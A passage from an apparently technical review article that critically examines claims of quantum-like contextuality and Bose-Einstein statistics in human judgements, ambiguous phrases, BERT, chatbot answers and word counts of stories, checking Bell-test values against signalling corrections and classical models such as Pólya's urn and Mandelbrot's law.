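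"Clothes", "Presents" and "Exercises" had the same structure. The last two experiments used four questions, two at a time. In "Directions", Alice had to choose similar directions at two forks in a path, and in "Coloured figures" she had to choose two figures of similar colour. All six results follow:

| Experiment | Amount above the limit |
|---|---|
| Meals | 1.361 |
| Clothes | 1.440 |
| Presents | 1.548 |
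| Exercises | 1.223 |
| Directions | 0.758 |
| Coloured figures | −0.984 |

The negative result for the coloured figures confirms that the instructions alone don't produce contextuality. Cervantes and Dzhafarov later looked for it in individuals instead of groups, and *True Contextuality in a Psychophysical Experiment* (2018) reports it in single observers who made repeated visual judgements with five possible answers. Busemeyer had pointed out to them that the "respondents" in such a test need not be people, and researchers have since run similar tests on text and language models.

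### A coin toss that reaches 4

A respondent who sees both questions can get the highest possible score by tossing a coin. She answers +1 to the first question on heads and −1 on tails. She then gives the same answer to the second question if the context is A′B′, A′B or AB′, and the opposite answer if it is AB.

The correlations are 1, 1, 1 and −1, so the CHSH value is 4. Each answer is +1 half the time in every context, so there is no signalling to subtract. Contextuality-by-Default counts these data as contextual to the greatest possible degree, although a coin and a simple rule generated them.

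Physicists call this pattern a Popescu–Rohrlich box, after the two physicists who described it in 1994. Quantum theory doesn't allow separated particles to produce it. *On Contextuality as a Feature of Logic and Probability Theory* (2026) explains that distributions of this kind can let two parties coordinate without communicating. The respondent with the coin can coordinate her answers without such a distribution because she can read both questions.

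In *A mechanical model of a PR-Box*, Filk (2015) designed a classical device that produces the same pattern. One side of the device passes its question and a random bit to the other. Two people can't use the device to send each other messages, so it looks contextual from outside even though its sides signal internally.

*Contextuality in Human Decision Making in the Presence of Direct Influences* (Yearsley and Halliwell, 2019) uses this argument against the experiments with Alice. A participant can choose the first course at random, using the observed probabilities to match any uneven preferences, and then choose a second course with the opposite calorie level. This model fits the data exactly, so the data don't rule out an ordinary explanation. The fit doesn't show that people choose this way, because the model takes its probabilities from the data.

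Basieva and colleagues would accept much of this, since they describe classical models themselves. In one, a participant silently picks an option for each course and, if the instructions forbid the combination, changes one at random. This model always produces contextual data, so it doesn't fit the results for the coloured figures. Another has seven adjustable numbers and exactly fits the three shares in an experiment like "Meals". Basieva and colleagues say that contextuality analysis describes the structure of data and doesn't compete with psychological models.

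The phrase "beats direct influences" in their title is easy to misread. In their theory, a direct influence is a change in the overall share of people giving an answer. The rule "choose the opposite of what you just chose" is an influence in the everyday sense, but it can leave every share unchanged.

Jones (2019), in *Relating Causal and Probabilistic Approaches to Contextuality*, made the connection between the two meanings precise by proving that data are contextual in this theory exactly when every classical model of them needs hidden influences. An influence is hidden when a change of context moves some people's answers in one direction and others' in the opposite direction, so that the changes at least partly cancel in the average. For example, if participants toss coins in "Meals", replacing the starter with a dessert would move some from burger to beans and equally many from beans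 to burger.

Dzhafarov defends the theory with a "no-conspiracy" principle, according to which influences seldom cancel so neatly. Cervantes and Dzhafarov add that all the examples of hidden influences they know of are artificial. The principle may be a good one for physics, but the instructions in the experiments with Alice require people to make one choice depend on the other, and the effects will largely cancel without any conspiracy in a group whose preferences are fairly evenly divided.

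Jones also points out that a classical model can reproduce any data if nothing restricts how context influences the answers. A Bell test is therefore informative only when there is some restriction. Relativity provides one for distant particles. Yearsley and Halliwell see no equivalent in psychology and suspect that no psychology experiment could exclude these contextual influences.

*Contextuality, Complementarity, Signaling, and Bell tests* (2022) makes the related point that even if different brain regions handle the two questions, physical signals still pass between them. It suggests that questions drawing on separate mental resources might reduce signalling. That would make the data cleaner but wouldn't deal with the coin toss, which involves no signalling.

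An experimenter could enforce separation by putting two people in different rooms and asking each one question. They could agree on a strategy beforehand, but neither would know which question the other had received. The derivation of the limit would then apply, and people with ordinary coins could not exceed 2. Aerts and Sozzo estimated a value of −0.20 if one person chose the animal and another independently chose the sound, so the violation in their experiment depends on one person choosing the whole sentence.

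Other researchers have tried to account for causal influences in the analysis. *An Extension Of Combinatorial Contextuality For Cognitive Protocols* (2022) warns that a violation may come from causal influences instead of true contextuality. Using the Popescu–Rohrlich box as an example, it examines the possible causal influences between the variables. In 2023 Peter Bruza and colleagues also distinguished contextuality from context-sensitivity. The distinction is useful, but applying it requires assumptions about which influences are possible, and researchers can't derive those assumptions from the answers in the four contexts alone.

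### Measuring the sentence as a whole

The Brussels group acknowledges the signalling in The Animal Acts and replies that quantum theory can still describe it. The usual quantum model for two particles has four dimensions, one for each combination of answers. The state may be entangled, meaning it doesn't split into one state for each particle. But each measurement acts on only one particle, which makes signalling impossible. So the usual model can't fit The Animal Acts, even though its value of 2.42 is below the quantum maximum of 2.83.

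*Quantum Structure in Cognition, Origins, Developments, Successes and Expectations* proposes that the measurements are entangled too. Choosing "The Tiger Growls" is then one measurement of the whole sentence and can't be split into a choice of animal and a choice of sound. *Entanglement in Cognition violating Bell Inequalities Beyond Cirel'son's Bound* (2021) applies the same approach to "The Animal eats the Food" and to CHSH values above Cirel'son's bound of about 2.83. The bound applies only when each measurement acts on one side, so a quantum model with entangled measurements can exceed it. *Turing Video-based Cognitive Tests to Handle Entangled Concepts* (2024) says that entanglement captures the new meaning people create when they combine concepts.

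Treating the sentence as a whole is reasonable because participants chose among whole sentences, but the model then rules out almost nothing. In each context, it represents the four sentences by four perpendicular directions and calculates their probabilities with the Born rule. For any state vector and any four probabilities that add up to one, some set of perpendicular directions gives exactly those probabilities. If researchers can choose new directions for each context, they can fit any results, including the extreme case in which everyone agrees.

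They can do this with any state vector, even one that isn't entangled, so a successful fit doesn't show that *Animal* and *Acts* are in an entangled state.

The model would make testable predictions if the directions stayed fixed while the state changed. Researchers could fit the directions to "The Animal Acts", then ask new participants about "The Animal Acts in the Living Room", which should favour the cat. With the directions fixed, the model could fail because it would have only the six adjustable numbers of a four-dimensional state vector to fit twelve independent shares from the four contexts.

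## Tests on ambiguous phrases and large language models

Researchers can also run a Bell test on texts that people have already written. *On the Quantum-like Contextuality of Ambiguous Phrases* (Wang, Sadrzadeh and colleagues, 2021) uses two-word phrases in which both words are ambiguous. A coach can be a trainer or a bus, and a boxer can be a fighter or a dog. To lap is to overtake on a track or to drink, and to file is to store a document or to smooth a surface. Pairing each noun with each verb gives four phrases, which serve as the four contexts of a CHSH test. Each word is treated as a question, and its meaning in the phrase is the answer.

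Wang and colleagues searched two collections of British text, of 100 million and 2 billion words, and judged the meaning of each example themselves. In the table, trainer, fighter, overtaking and storing count as +1:

| Phrase | Share of each reading | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Coach laps | Trainer overtakes 2/11, trainer drinks 7/11, bus overtakes 2/11 | −0.64 |
| Coach files | Trainer stores 43/44, trainer smooths 1/44 | 0.95 |
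| Boxer laps | Fighter overtakes 11/53, fighter drinks 22/53, dog overtakes 8/53, dog drinks 12/53 | −0.13 |
| Boxer files | Fighter stores 35/54, fighter smooths 19/54 | 0.30 |

The CHSH value is at most 1.76 wherever the minus sign is placed, so these phrases stay within the classical limit of 2 even without a correction for signalling. The signalling is large, with a total change in the averages of 1.79. For example, "coach" always means a trainer when it is the subject of "file", but it means a bus in two out of eleven cases when it is the subject of "lap". Signalling is normal in language, and *A Quantum-Inspired Analysis of Human Disambiguation Processes* (2024) points out that research on how people read ambiguous phrases would lead us to expect it.

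Another set of phrases looked contextual when Wang and colleagues asked only which readings make sense. A pitcher is a jug or a baseball player, and to tap is to touch or to record secretly. They allowed these readings:

- **Tap pitcher:** touch a jug, touch a player or record a player.
- **Tap cabinet:** touch furniture or record a government.
- **Box pitcher:** pack a jug or fight a player.
- **Box cabinet:** pack furniture or fight a government.

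Suppose each word keeps one meaning throughout, and "tap pitcher" means touching a player. Then "tap cabinet" must mean touching furniture, so "box" must mean packing in "box cabinet". But the pitcher is a player, so "box" must mean fighting in "box pitcher". No fixed set of meanings therefore allows this reading of "tap pitcher", although the reading makes sense. The argument rules out only that a word keeps its meaning from phrase to phrase, and ambiguous words are already known to change meaning. The pattern also disappeared in the actual texts. "Tap pitcher" never meant recording a pitcher's calls, "box cabinet" sometimes meant figuratively putting ministers in boxes, and the shares of each reading showed no contextuality once Wang and colleagues allowed for signalling.

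They did find contextuality in two word pairs that work in either order. In "adopt a boxer", 29/30 of the examples were about literally adopting a dog, and 1/30 used "adopt" figuratively with a fighter. In "a boxer adopts", a quarter were about a fighter literally adopting and three-quarters about a dog figuratively adopting. The correlations between the two words' senses are −1 and +1, a difference of 2, while the averages change by a total of 1.87. The excess of 0.13 would vanish if "adopt a boxer" had no figurative examples. Wang and colleagues estimated a more than 56% chance that a new sample drawn from the same distribution would show no contextuality. For the other pair, "throw" and "pitcher", the excess is larger, at 0.93, but the estimated chance was still more than 8%.

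### Fifty-two million sentence sets

Lo, Sadrzadeh and Mansfield (2024), in *Quantum-Like Contextuality in Large Language Models*, replaced the hand-sorted examples with BERT, a language model that predicts a hidden word from the words on both sides of it. They built sets of three sentences like these, each following "There is an apple and a strawberry":

1. The ___ is red and the same one is round.
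2. The ___ is round and the same one is sweet.
3. The ___ is sweet and the other one is red.

The first two sentences together imply that the red fruit is the sweet one, and the third contradicts this. So no fixed set of answers fits all three, as with the meals participants chose for Alice.

Lo and colleagues took BERT's probability for each noun in the blank and rescaled the two to add up to one. The probabilities came from token scores, the numbers a model calculates for each possible word or piece of a word, and not from repeated sampling. Lo and colleagues didn't get a separate answer from BERT for the second adjective but inferred it from "the same one" or "the other one", which fixes the correlations at 1, 1 and −1 whatever BERT's probabilities are. The combination of correlations is then 3, against a limit of 1, so the data are contextual under Contextuality-by-Default whenever the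 averages change by less than 2 in total.

"Quantum-Like Contextuality in Large Language Models" tested BERT on 51,966,480 sets of three sentences, built with nouns and adjectives from the Simple English Wikipedia. Under Contextuality-by-Default, 36,938,948 sets (71.1%) were contextual. Only 77,118 (0.148%) were contextual under a second test, which comes from sheaf theory, the mathematics of fitting local pieces into a whole. Both tests allow for signalling, but the second is much stricter. For these sentences, it requires BERT's probabilities to be close to even, between 0.417 and 0.583 for each noun in all three sentences.

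The 71.1% is not much higher than random numbers would produce. If the three probabilities were independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, two-thirds of the sets would be contextual under Contextuality-by-Default and 0.46% under the sheaf test. The first share is high because any set counts as contextual if the second probability lies between the other two, as long as neither of those is exactly 0 or 1. Many other sets also count.

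A program that ignored the adjectives and gave "apple" a probability of 0.99 every time would also pass the test. Red would go with the apple 99% of the time in the first sentence and 1% of the time in the third, a change of 1.96 in the average. Lo and colleagues found BERT's total change sharply concentrated around 2, and they suggest that BERT, like this program, often gives the same noun a high probability in all three sentences.

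They also tested four possible predictors of contextuality. BERT represents each word by a vector, and they showed that its relative probabilities for two nouns depend on the difference between the nouns' vectors. When the vectors are close, the probabilities tend to be more even, which favours contextuality. Distance between the vectors was the best predictor, but it explained less than 1% of the variation in either measure of signalling. Among the 1% of noun pairs with the most similar meanings, it explained about 8% of the variation in the sheaf measure and 6% in the other, and the contextual shares rose to 0.50% and 81.8%.

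Lo and colleagues take their results as a sign that quantum methods may have an advantage in language tasks, though they grant that nobody has shown one. The results don't make such an advantage more likely, because an ordinary computer produced all 52 million of them and the contradiction among the sentences came from the people who wrote the template.

### What a violation can mean for a program

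The models behind today's chatbots take the whole prompt as input and calculate a probability for each possible next token. The computer picks a token with a random number generator, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Because every step is ordinary arithmetic on ordinary chips, the program is an exact classical model of its own answers, with the prompt as the context variable.

A Bell violation can therefore only rule out models in which the answer to one question doesn't depend on the other question. It can't show that a language model's behavior is beyond what classical probability can describe. If both questions are in the prompt, there is no reason to expect that independence. Sienicki (2026) makes this objection to the tests described next, arguing that the usual conclusion from a Bell test doesn't follow because the program's internal state depends on which questions are in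 the prompt.

### The Animal Acts, with ChatGPT and Gemini

Aerts, Aerts Arguëlles and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Quantum Structure in AI Language*, repeated The Animal Acts with ChatGPT (GPT-5.5 Thinking) and Gemini (1.5 Pro). They first led each chatbot through the four contexts in a conversation. Both gave one kind of answer in each context, and the CHSH value was 4 for both. They then asked each chatbot to do the test 81 times, once for each person in the original experiment. One prompt encouraged imagination and originality, and the other left that instruction out. The CHSH values were 2.25 and 3.09 for ChatGPT, and 2.12 and 4 for Gemini.

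These figures come from repeated answers, not token scores. The 81 repetitions are not equivalent to answers from 81 people, because Aerts and colleagues divided them among only eight sessions, and within a session a chatbot could take its earlier answers into account.

Aerts and colleagues did not correct for signalling. They published the full set of shares for ChatGPT, however, so the correction is easy to make:

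| Respondents | CHSH value | Total change in averages | Distance below the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 81 people | 2.42 | 3.78 | 3.36 |
| ChatGPT, imaginative prompt | 2.25 | 3.75 | 3.51 |
| ChatGPT, plain prompt | 3.09 | 4.50 | 3.41 |

None of these data are contextual. With the plain prompt, ChatGPT chose the tiger 78% of the time when the sounds were growling and whinnying, but 4% of the time when they were snorting and meowing. The guided conversations, which gave a value of 4, are the extreme case, described in the section on Bell tests, in which everyone agrees.

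An earlier version of the paper called the value of 4 "much stronger entanglement". Sienicki points out that 4 is above the quantum maximum, so it can't be a stronger form of quantum entanglement. The published version argues instead that a violation proves the probabilities don't obey Kolmogorov's axioms. It also says that signalling matters for tests of distant particles, whereas tests of language concern how a shared field of meaning is organised. But, as with the original data, a violation doesn't prove that the probabilities break the axioms when there is this much signalling. Each of the four contexts has four ordinary probabilities that add up to one, which is enough to satisfy the axioms.

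### Agents that cannot see each other's prompts

Sienicki suggests a better test, in which isolated copies of a model play the two sides and a random process chooses the questions. Agostino, Le Thien and colleagues came closer to this in *The production of meaning in the processing of natural language* (2026). They had four copies of a model interpret a sentence with two ambiguous words, such as "bank" and "bat". The copies shared no information, and each had its own persona, such as a bus driver or a foreign surgeon. Another model call then sorted each interpretation into one of two common meanings.

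Agostino and colleagues ran about 32,700 trials on 32 models, with five word pairs and up to 27 combinations of the settings that control how randomly a model picks its words. Of 1,621 combinations of model, word pair and settings, 577 (35.6%) gave an absolute CHSH value above 2, and some reached 4. They conclude that no assignment of fixed meanings to a model's internal states can account for the results.

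This design should make a violation impossible. If each copy gives one answer per trial, the four products from each trial always combine to 2 or −2, for the reason given in the section on Bell tests, so the average across trials can't exceed 2. Values above 2 must therefore have another cause, such as incomplete trials, separate answers for different pairs of copies, or the way the correlations were calculated.

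If each pair of copies answered separately, chance would be enough to produce results above 2. Each combination had only ten trials, so the standard error would be up to 0.32 for each correlation and up to 0.63 for the sum of four. The values for every model cluster around 2, with standard deviations from 0.22 to 0.64. When the true value is at or just below 2, errors of that size will put a good share of the results above 2.

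Agostino and colleagues also found that the spread of a model's CHSH values was almost unrelated to its scores on knowledge tests, and only weakly related to how often it made things up or accepted nonsense. They infer that the CHSH value measures something that other tests don't, but a spread caused by noise would also be unrelated to those scores.

The paper does not correct for signalling. An earlier paper by the same group, *A quantum semantic framework for natural language processing* (2025), acknowledges that signalling can complicate the interpretation of Bell inequalities. Truly separate copies shouldn't show any signalling, so any beyond sampling error would have shown that something had gone wrong.

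### A pronoun for somebody else

Kumar, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Failure of contextual invariance in large language models*, asked five freely downloadable models to choose "he" or "she" in sentences such as "The mechanic called to inform the customer that ___ had completed the repair". In some trials, a preceding sentence used a pronoun for the customer, which gives no information about the mechanic's gender. They collected at least 200 valid answers in each setting.

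The irrelevant pronoun had a large effect. In most of the models, it gave more information about the answer than anything else the researchers measured, including stereotypes about the mechanic's job. Kumar and colleagues then applied Contextuality-by-Default to 180 pairs of sentences to test whether any contextuality remained after subtracting the signalling. They report contextuality in 19% of the pairs for Qwen 2.5 7B, 22% for Llama 3.1 8B, 27% for GPT-OSS 20B, 39% for Gemma 3 12B and 52% for Phi-4.

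Their published formula can't produce these figures. It calculates the correlation between two pronouns by multiplying their averages. If the averages are x and y with the sentences in one order, and x′ and y′ in the other, then

|xy − x′y′| ≤ |x − x′| + |y − y′|

because no average is larger than 1 in size. The left side is the change in the correlation and the right side is the signalling. Subtracting one from the other can never leave a positive number, so the formula would find no contextuality in any data whatsoever. The reported percentages must come from a different calculation, and they are not usable evidence until somebody repeats the analysis with correlations measured directly.

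There is also a simpler explanation for the effect of the irrelevant pronoun. When Kumar and colleagues asked the models which of two people the blank referred to, the models were right only 45% to 74% of the time. A model that takes the blank to mean the customer would be likely to reuse the customer's pronoun. Even so, a bias measured with isolated sentences may not carry over to longer texts, as the study warns.

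### The QQ equality with near-certain answers

Kang (2026), in *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality*, tested the language model Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 on 18 pairs of survey questions, ten of them from old polls, asking each pair in both orders. Kang read the token scores for the two possible answers to the first question, then added each answer to the conversation in turn and read the scores for the second question. This gives the joint probabilities directly. Kang warns that multiplying separately measured averages would miss the influence of the first answer on the second.

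With a tolerance of 0.02, 13 of the 18 pairs violated the equality and five satisfied it. Kang advises against concluding much from either number because the answers were saturated. For 17 of the 18 pairs, the model gave one answer a probability above 0.99 at more than half of the points Kang measured. Seven of eight pairs remained saturated even when the model was told to answer as a survey respondent from the year of the poll.

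An arbitrary choice of labels could also reverse the result. Thirteen pairs used the letters A and B for the answers, and Kang tried both ways of assigning them. Swapping the letters changed q from −0.56 to +0.92 in one pair, and changed whether the model satisfied the equality in four. All the technical checks had passed, so the scores were accurate, but they were very different from the spread of opinion in a poll, because asking one model repeatedly is more like asking one person with fixed views repeatedly than like asking a thousand people.

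Kang also proved that satisfying the equality wouldn't be evidence of a quantum-like process. His classical model is like the minimal repeat-choice model from the section on opinion polls, except that the two answers are independent whenever the respondent doesn't repeat the first one. The chance of two different answers is again the same in either order, so the model satisfies the equality.

Kang also works out what happens when people repeat one answer more often than the other. Suppose people say yes to question A 70% of the time and to question B 40% of the time when each comes first. If they repeat a yes half the time but a no only 30% of the time, q is −0.06. The value of q moves further from zero as the gap between the two yes rates grows, and a researcher with enough varied answers could look for this pattern.

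Kang's method accounts for signalling, and it did not confirm contextuality in any of the pairs, though two were undecided under the direct prompt. This result is weak evidence about the model, because completely fixed answers can never be contextual under Contextuality-by-Default.

In *Evaluating Sovereign Enterprise Language Models with Ontology-Guided Distillation and Contextuality Auditing*, Luong Tuan (2026) asked Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma 4 31B for pairs of decisions about invented business cases, such as whether an action was permitted and how risky it was. Repeated sampling was again a problem, because in most contexts all 12 answers were identical. After the full correction for signalling, contextuality was zero in all eight groups for each model.

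An earlier version of Luong Tuan's analysis subtracted only half of the signalling. In one insurance case, Gemma's CHSH value was 3.83 and the averages changed by 1.83, so subtracting the full change leaves exactly 2. The earlier version subtracted half the change, which left a false excess of 0.92 above 2.

### Evolutionary convergence

Aerts and colleagues draw a much broader conclusion from their results, that there is a "systematic emergence of non-classical quantum-like structures in conceptual-linguistic domains", whether a human or a machine is using the language. In their account, biological evolution slowly gave human thought and language this structure, and language models are acquiring it much faster through training. They call this evolutionary convergence. They locate the shared structure in the vectors that represent meaning in a language model, and they consider these vectors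 more essential than the underlying neural network.

The Bell tests don't support the first part of this claim, since the answers of people and of ChatGPT both have classical explanations. The resemblance between the results isn't very close either. The values for the separate prompts run from 2.12 to 4, nearly the whole range above the classical limit. Aerts and colleagues average the two prompts to get 2.67 for ChatGPT and 3.06 for Gemini, and call these results consistent with those from people. People and ChatGPT also made different choices. When the options were a tiger or a cat that growls or whinnies, 5% of people chose "The Cat Whinnies". ChatGPT never chose it with the imaginative prompt and chose it 22% of the time with the plain one.

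"Convergence" is also the wrong word for a similarity between people and language models. In biology, it means that separate lineages arrive at similar traits independently, as birds and bats did with wings. Language models learn from text that people wrote, so the similarity is more like inheritance. Aerts and colleagues make much the same point about the stories that chatbots wrote for them, whose word counts are the other half of their evidence. They write that one would expect the stories to follow the same statistics because the training texts are largely human.

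Searches of large text collections also reportedly gave results similar to those of the tests on people. Text collections have no cognition, so this similarity cannot be cognitive convergence. If the pattern is already in the text, a model could pick it up by learning which words occur together. Researchers could check this by using simple counts of phrases like "the tiger growls" to predict the choices of people and of chatbots across many new combinations. A deeper explanation would be needed only if a similarity remained after accounting for those counts. To qualify as convergence, that similarity would also have to appear in models that had not learned from human writing.

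## Word counts and Bose-Einstein statistics

The other half of Aerts and colleagues' evidence for quantum structure in machine-written text comes from word counts. It is based on a 2019 proposal by Aerts and Lester Beltran that the words of a story behave like a gas of quantum particles.

The particles of a gas spread over energy levels, with more at low levels than at high ones. For classical particles, the number at energy E follows the Maxwell-Boltzmann formula, which falls exponentially. Photons and other particles of the kind physicists call bosons follow the Bose-Einstein formula, which can crowd far more of them into the lowest levels:

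Maxwell-Boltzmann: N(E) = 1/(C e^(E/D))

Bose-Einstein: N(E) = 1/(A e^(E/B) − 1)

A, B, C and D are constants. In physics, B and D are proportional to the temperature.

### Turning ranks into energy levels

Words have no obvious energy, so Aerts and Beltran assigned one as follows:

1. Count how often each word occurs and rank the words from most to least frequent.
2. Give the most frequent word energy 0, the next energy 1, and so on.
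3. Multiply each word's count by its energy and add up the results. This is the text's total energy.
4. Choose A and B so that the Bose-Einstein formula gives the right number of words and the right total energy. Do the same with C and D for the other formula.

They began with the Winnie-the-Pooh story in which Piglet meets a Heffalump. It has 2,655 words, 543 of them different, and a total energy of 242,891. This gives A = 1.0078 and B = 593.51. Some of the results are:

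| Word | Energy | Actual count | Bose-Einstein | Maxwell-Boltzmann |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| And | 0 | 133 | 129.1 | 28.3 |
| He | 1 | 111 | 105.8 | 28.0 |
| Said | 6 | 61 | 55.6 | 26.5 |
| Honey | 23 | 20 | 21.0 | 22.1 |
| Thought | 54 | 10 | 9.6 | 15.9 |
| You've | 542 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.1 |

The Bose-Einstein formula clearly fits better. In *A Planck Radiation and Quantization Scheme for Human Cognition and Language* (2022), Aerts and Beltran stress that they could not adjust any parameters to favour it, and that their idea would have been wrong if neither formula had fitted. Their argument is fair for this story, because the two totals fix both constants.

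Aerts and Beltran made further adjustments to fit other texts. For H. G. Wells's "The Magic Shop", they added 2,347 words absent from the story, such as "garden" and "okay", because these could have appeared in a similar story. For *Gulliver's Travels*, which has 103,184 words, the formula predicted 16,454 uses of "the", but Swift used it 5,838 times. Raising each energy to the power 1.08 reduced the prediction to 5,306. Across all the texts they tried, the best-fitting power was between 0.75 and 1.25.

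*Identifying Quantum Mechanical Statistics in Italian Corpora* (Aerts, Aerts Argüelles and colleagues, 2024) reports good fits for five Italian literary texts. The published constants reproduce the word count for three texts, but give only about 60% of it for the other two, by Manzoni and Foscolo. The table rows for those two must therefore contain a mistake or depend on a power that the paper doesn't mention.

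### Stories by ChatGPT and Gemini

For their 2026 paper on AI language, Aerts and colleagues explained their research to ChatGPT and Gemini and asked each for a Winnie-the-Pooh story in the style of A. A. Milne. Gemini also wrote one in the style of Wells. The researchers report that all three stories follow the Bose-Einstein formula.

Gemini's Pooh story has 2,861 words, 822 of them different. Its most frequent word, "a", occurs 132 times. The Bose-Einstein formula predicts 185 and the Maxwell-Boltzmann formula 23. For "the", the actual count is 98 and the Bose-Einstein prediction is 103. The Bose-Einstein prediction for "a" is 40% too high, even though Aerts and colleagues chose a power of 0.8 because it fitted best. They call the fit almost complete.

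They noticed that short stories usually need a power below 1 and novels a power above 1. They suggest that a novel may confine its words more tightly, as a box confines a particle, whose energy levels grow further apart. They proposed this explanation after doing the fits and don't test it.

### Comparison with Zipf's law

In the 1930s the linguist George Zipf popularised the finding that a word's frequency rank multiplied by its count is roughly constant. The tenth most common word occurs about a tenth as often as the most common one. Aerts and Beltran assign each word an energy equal to its Zipf rank minus one.

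Sienicki and Sienicki (2025), in *Revised comment on the paper titled "The Origin of Quantum Mechanical Statistics"*, show how close the two formulas are. When E is much smaller than B, e^(E/B) is approximately 1 + E/B, so

N(E) ≈ B/(AE + B(A − 1))

If A is close enough to 1, the last term hardly matters except for the most common words, and N(E) is close to B/E, which is Zipf's law. For the Milne story, the approximation is about 594/(E + 4.6).

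Benoît Mandelbrot had added a constant of this kind and an exponent to Zipf's law in the 1950s, giving c/(E + b)^a. With a = 1.12, b = 5.46 and c = 895, his formula matches both of the Milne story's totals to within 0.1%. For the six words in the table, it gives 134, 111, 58, 21, 9.2 and 0.8. These values are about as close as the Bose-Einstein fit, and closer for the most common words.

Mandelbrot's formula uses three constants here, though, and the Bose-Einstein formula only two. If we fix a at 1 and use the two totals to determine b and c, Mandelbrot's formula predicts 216 uses of "and", which is much too high. So the Bose-Einstein formula has an advantage for this story, but not for *Gulliver's Travels* or Gemini's story, where it needs a third constant too.

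The Brussels papers compare the Bose-Einstein formula only with an exponential. A better fit than an exponential shows very little, because Zipf's law had already shown that word counts don't fall exponentially with rank. Sienicki and Sienicki recommend comparing the formula with Mandelbrot's and with other standard models, using texts not used in the fitting.

The exponential also fails only because Aerts and Beltran set energy equal to rank. If a word's energy is the logarithm of E + b instead, the Maxwell-Boltzmann formula turns into Mandelbrot's:

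c e^(−a ln(E + b)) = c/(E + b)^a

The same story then looks like a classical gas. According to *Approaches to the classification of complex systems* (2022), Mandelbrot introduced a "temperature" of texts in 1951, equal to 1/a in this notation. The Bose formula wasn't new to linguistics either. *Application of a Quantum Ensemble Model to Linguistic Analysis* (2010) used it mainly to describe rare words, and treated "temperature" as a conventional name for one of the constants.

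Aerts and Beltran noticed the link with Zipf's law and hoped it would explain the law. They point out that their formula also reproduces the slight bend in real word counts, which earlier researchers had handled by adding constants. But to explain why "and" is common, they would need to know its energy without first counting how often it occurs.

Sassoli de Bianchi and Leporini (2026), two members of the group, agree that such an energy would be desirable and that nobody has defined one yet. They suggest combining the effort of producing a word, perhaps measured by its length, with a second part that reflects the word's place in the meaning of the text. Length alone is not enough, because in the Milne story "Christopher" occurs 14 times and the shorter word "put" only 7. The second part would therefore have to determine much of a word's energy, and it is harder to measure than the first.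 They still maintain that giving frequent words low energies is more than a convention.

### Shuffled and random texts

The Brussels group attributes the Bose-Einstein pattern to meaning, which they think draws words together in a story. But the formula uses only the word counts, so putting the words of the Milne story in alphabetical order would destroy the story without changing the fit. Sassoli de Bianchi and Leporini accept this and say that the group never claimed otherwise. In their view, the fit matters only alongside independent evidence that a system responds to meaning. The 2026 paper on ChatGPT and Gemini goes further and suggests that the pattern emerges from the meaning in the story.

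Aerts and colleagues tried to remove some of the meaning from the Italian texts by drawing words at random rather than shuffling the originals. For Italo Svevo's novel *Senilità*, they drew 63,339 words from the book's 9,024 different words, each equally likely on every draw. The most frequent word in the original, "di", occurs 2,120 times, while no word in the random text occurs more than 21 times.

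The Maxwell-Boltzmann formula fitted the randomised text much better than the original. The researchers judged the Bose-Einstein fit still reasonably good, although with their constants it predicts 14 uses of the most common word instead of 21. They compare randomising a text to heating a gas, which makes its particles behave more independently. But their procedure gives "di" the same chance of being picked as the rarest word in the novel, so it removes the differences in frequency that Zipf's law describes. Any formula close to Zipf's law would therefore fit the original better than the random version, whether or not meaning plays a role.

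### Bose-Einstein counting with a classical urn

The two kinds of statistics also differ in how they count arrangements. Suppose two particles can each be in one of two states. With Maxwell-Boltzmann counting, the probabilities are 1/4 for both in the first state, 1/4 for both in the second and 1/2 for one in each, because there are two ways to get one in each. With Bose-Einstein counting, swapping the particles doesn't create a new arrangement, so each of the three outcomes has probability 1/3.

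Aerts and Beltran (2021), in *Are Words the Quanta of Human Language?*, explain the word counts by saying that two uses of the same word are indistinguishable. Swapping one "cat" in a story for another changes nothing, but swapping two classical particles in the same state doesn't give a new arrangement either. Classical and Bose-Einstein counting differ only when the particles are in different states, and swapping "cat" with "dog" usually does change a story. The paper on Italian texts acknowledges this, and attributes the statistics partly to words not occurring independently, since a word that a text has used often is more likely to occur again.

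An ordinary random process can do that. Suppose a writer names two pets, choosing "cat" or "dog" each time. The chance of choosing a word is proportional to the number of times she has already used it, plus one. Her first choice is even. If she writes "cat", the weights are then 2 for "cat" and 1 for "dog", so she repeats "cat" with probability 2/3:

| Result | Independent choices | Past uses plus one |
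|---|---|---|
| Two cats | 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 | 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3 |
| Two dogs | 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 | 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3 |
| One of each | 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2 | 1/6 + 1/6 = 1/3 |

These are the Bose-Einstein probabilities, although the two choices are distinguishable because one comes first and the other second. The process is known as Pólya's urn. You draw a ball from an urn that starts with one ball of each colour, put it back with another of the same colour, and repeat.

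The result holds for any number of words and draws. With W words and n draws, a particular sequence that uses the words n₁, n₂, … times has probability

n₁! n₂! … (W − 1)!/(n + W − 1)!

There are n!/(n₁! n₂! …) sequences with those counts. Multiplying the two expressions cancels n₁!, n₂! and so on, so every set of counts is equally likely. If the writer names eleven animals, each of the twelve possible splits between cats and dogs has probability 1/12. The Brussels group had earlier looked for this pattern in phrases such as "two cats and nine dogs" and took it as a sign of quantum statistics.

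The simple urn doesn't reproduce the word counts of a whole story. With 543 words and 2,655 draws, the most frequent word would typically occur 30 to 40 times, far fewer than the 133 times "and" occurs in the story. Bosons whose states all had the same energy would give the same result. The Bose-Einstein fit does better because the ranking gives each word a different energy. A classical process can also get closer to real texts if new words can enter as the text grows. In Herbert Simon's model, one of the rivals Sienicki names, each word is either new or a repeat, and words are repeated in proportion to their past uses. This produces counts close to Zipf's law.

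### Words as quanta

Aerts and Beltran call the basic unit of language a "cogniton" and treat different words as its different energy states, much as red and blue light consist of photons with different energies. This view is based on what they call the conceptuality interpretation of quantum theory, in which quantum particles are more like concepts than objects. The phrase "eleven animals" doesn't distinguish one animal from another, even though eleven actual animals always differ. They think photons are indistinguishable for the same reason. They also think a measuring device acts on particles as a mind acts on words.

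Einstein wondered what mysterious force made photons depend on one another. In *The Origin of Quantum Mechanical Statistics*, Aerts, Aerts Argüelles and colleagues (2024) suggest that this force may be a physical counterpart of the way meaning connects the words of a story. In *Understanding without Consciousness*, Sassoli de Bianchi and Sassoli de Bianchi use quantum-like structure to support the view that language models understand meaning without being conscious. But they grant that a program that only pasted together existing texts would also match the Bose-Einstein formula.

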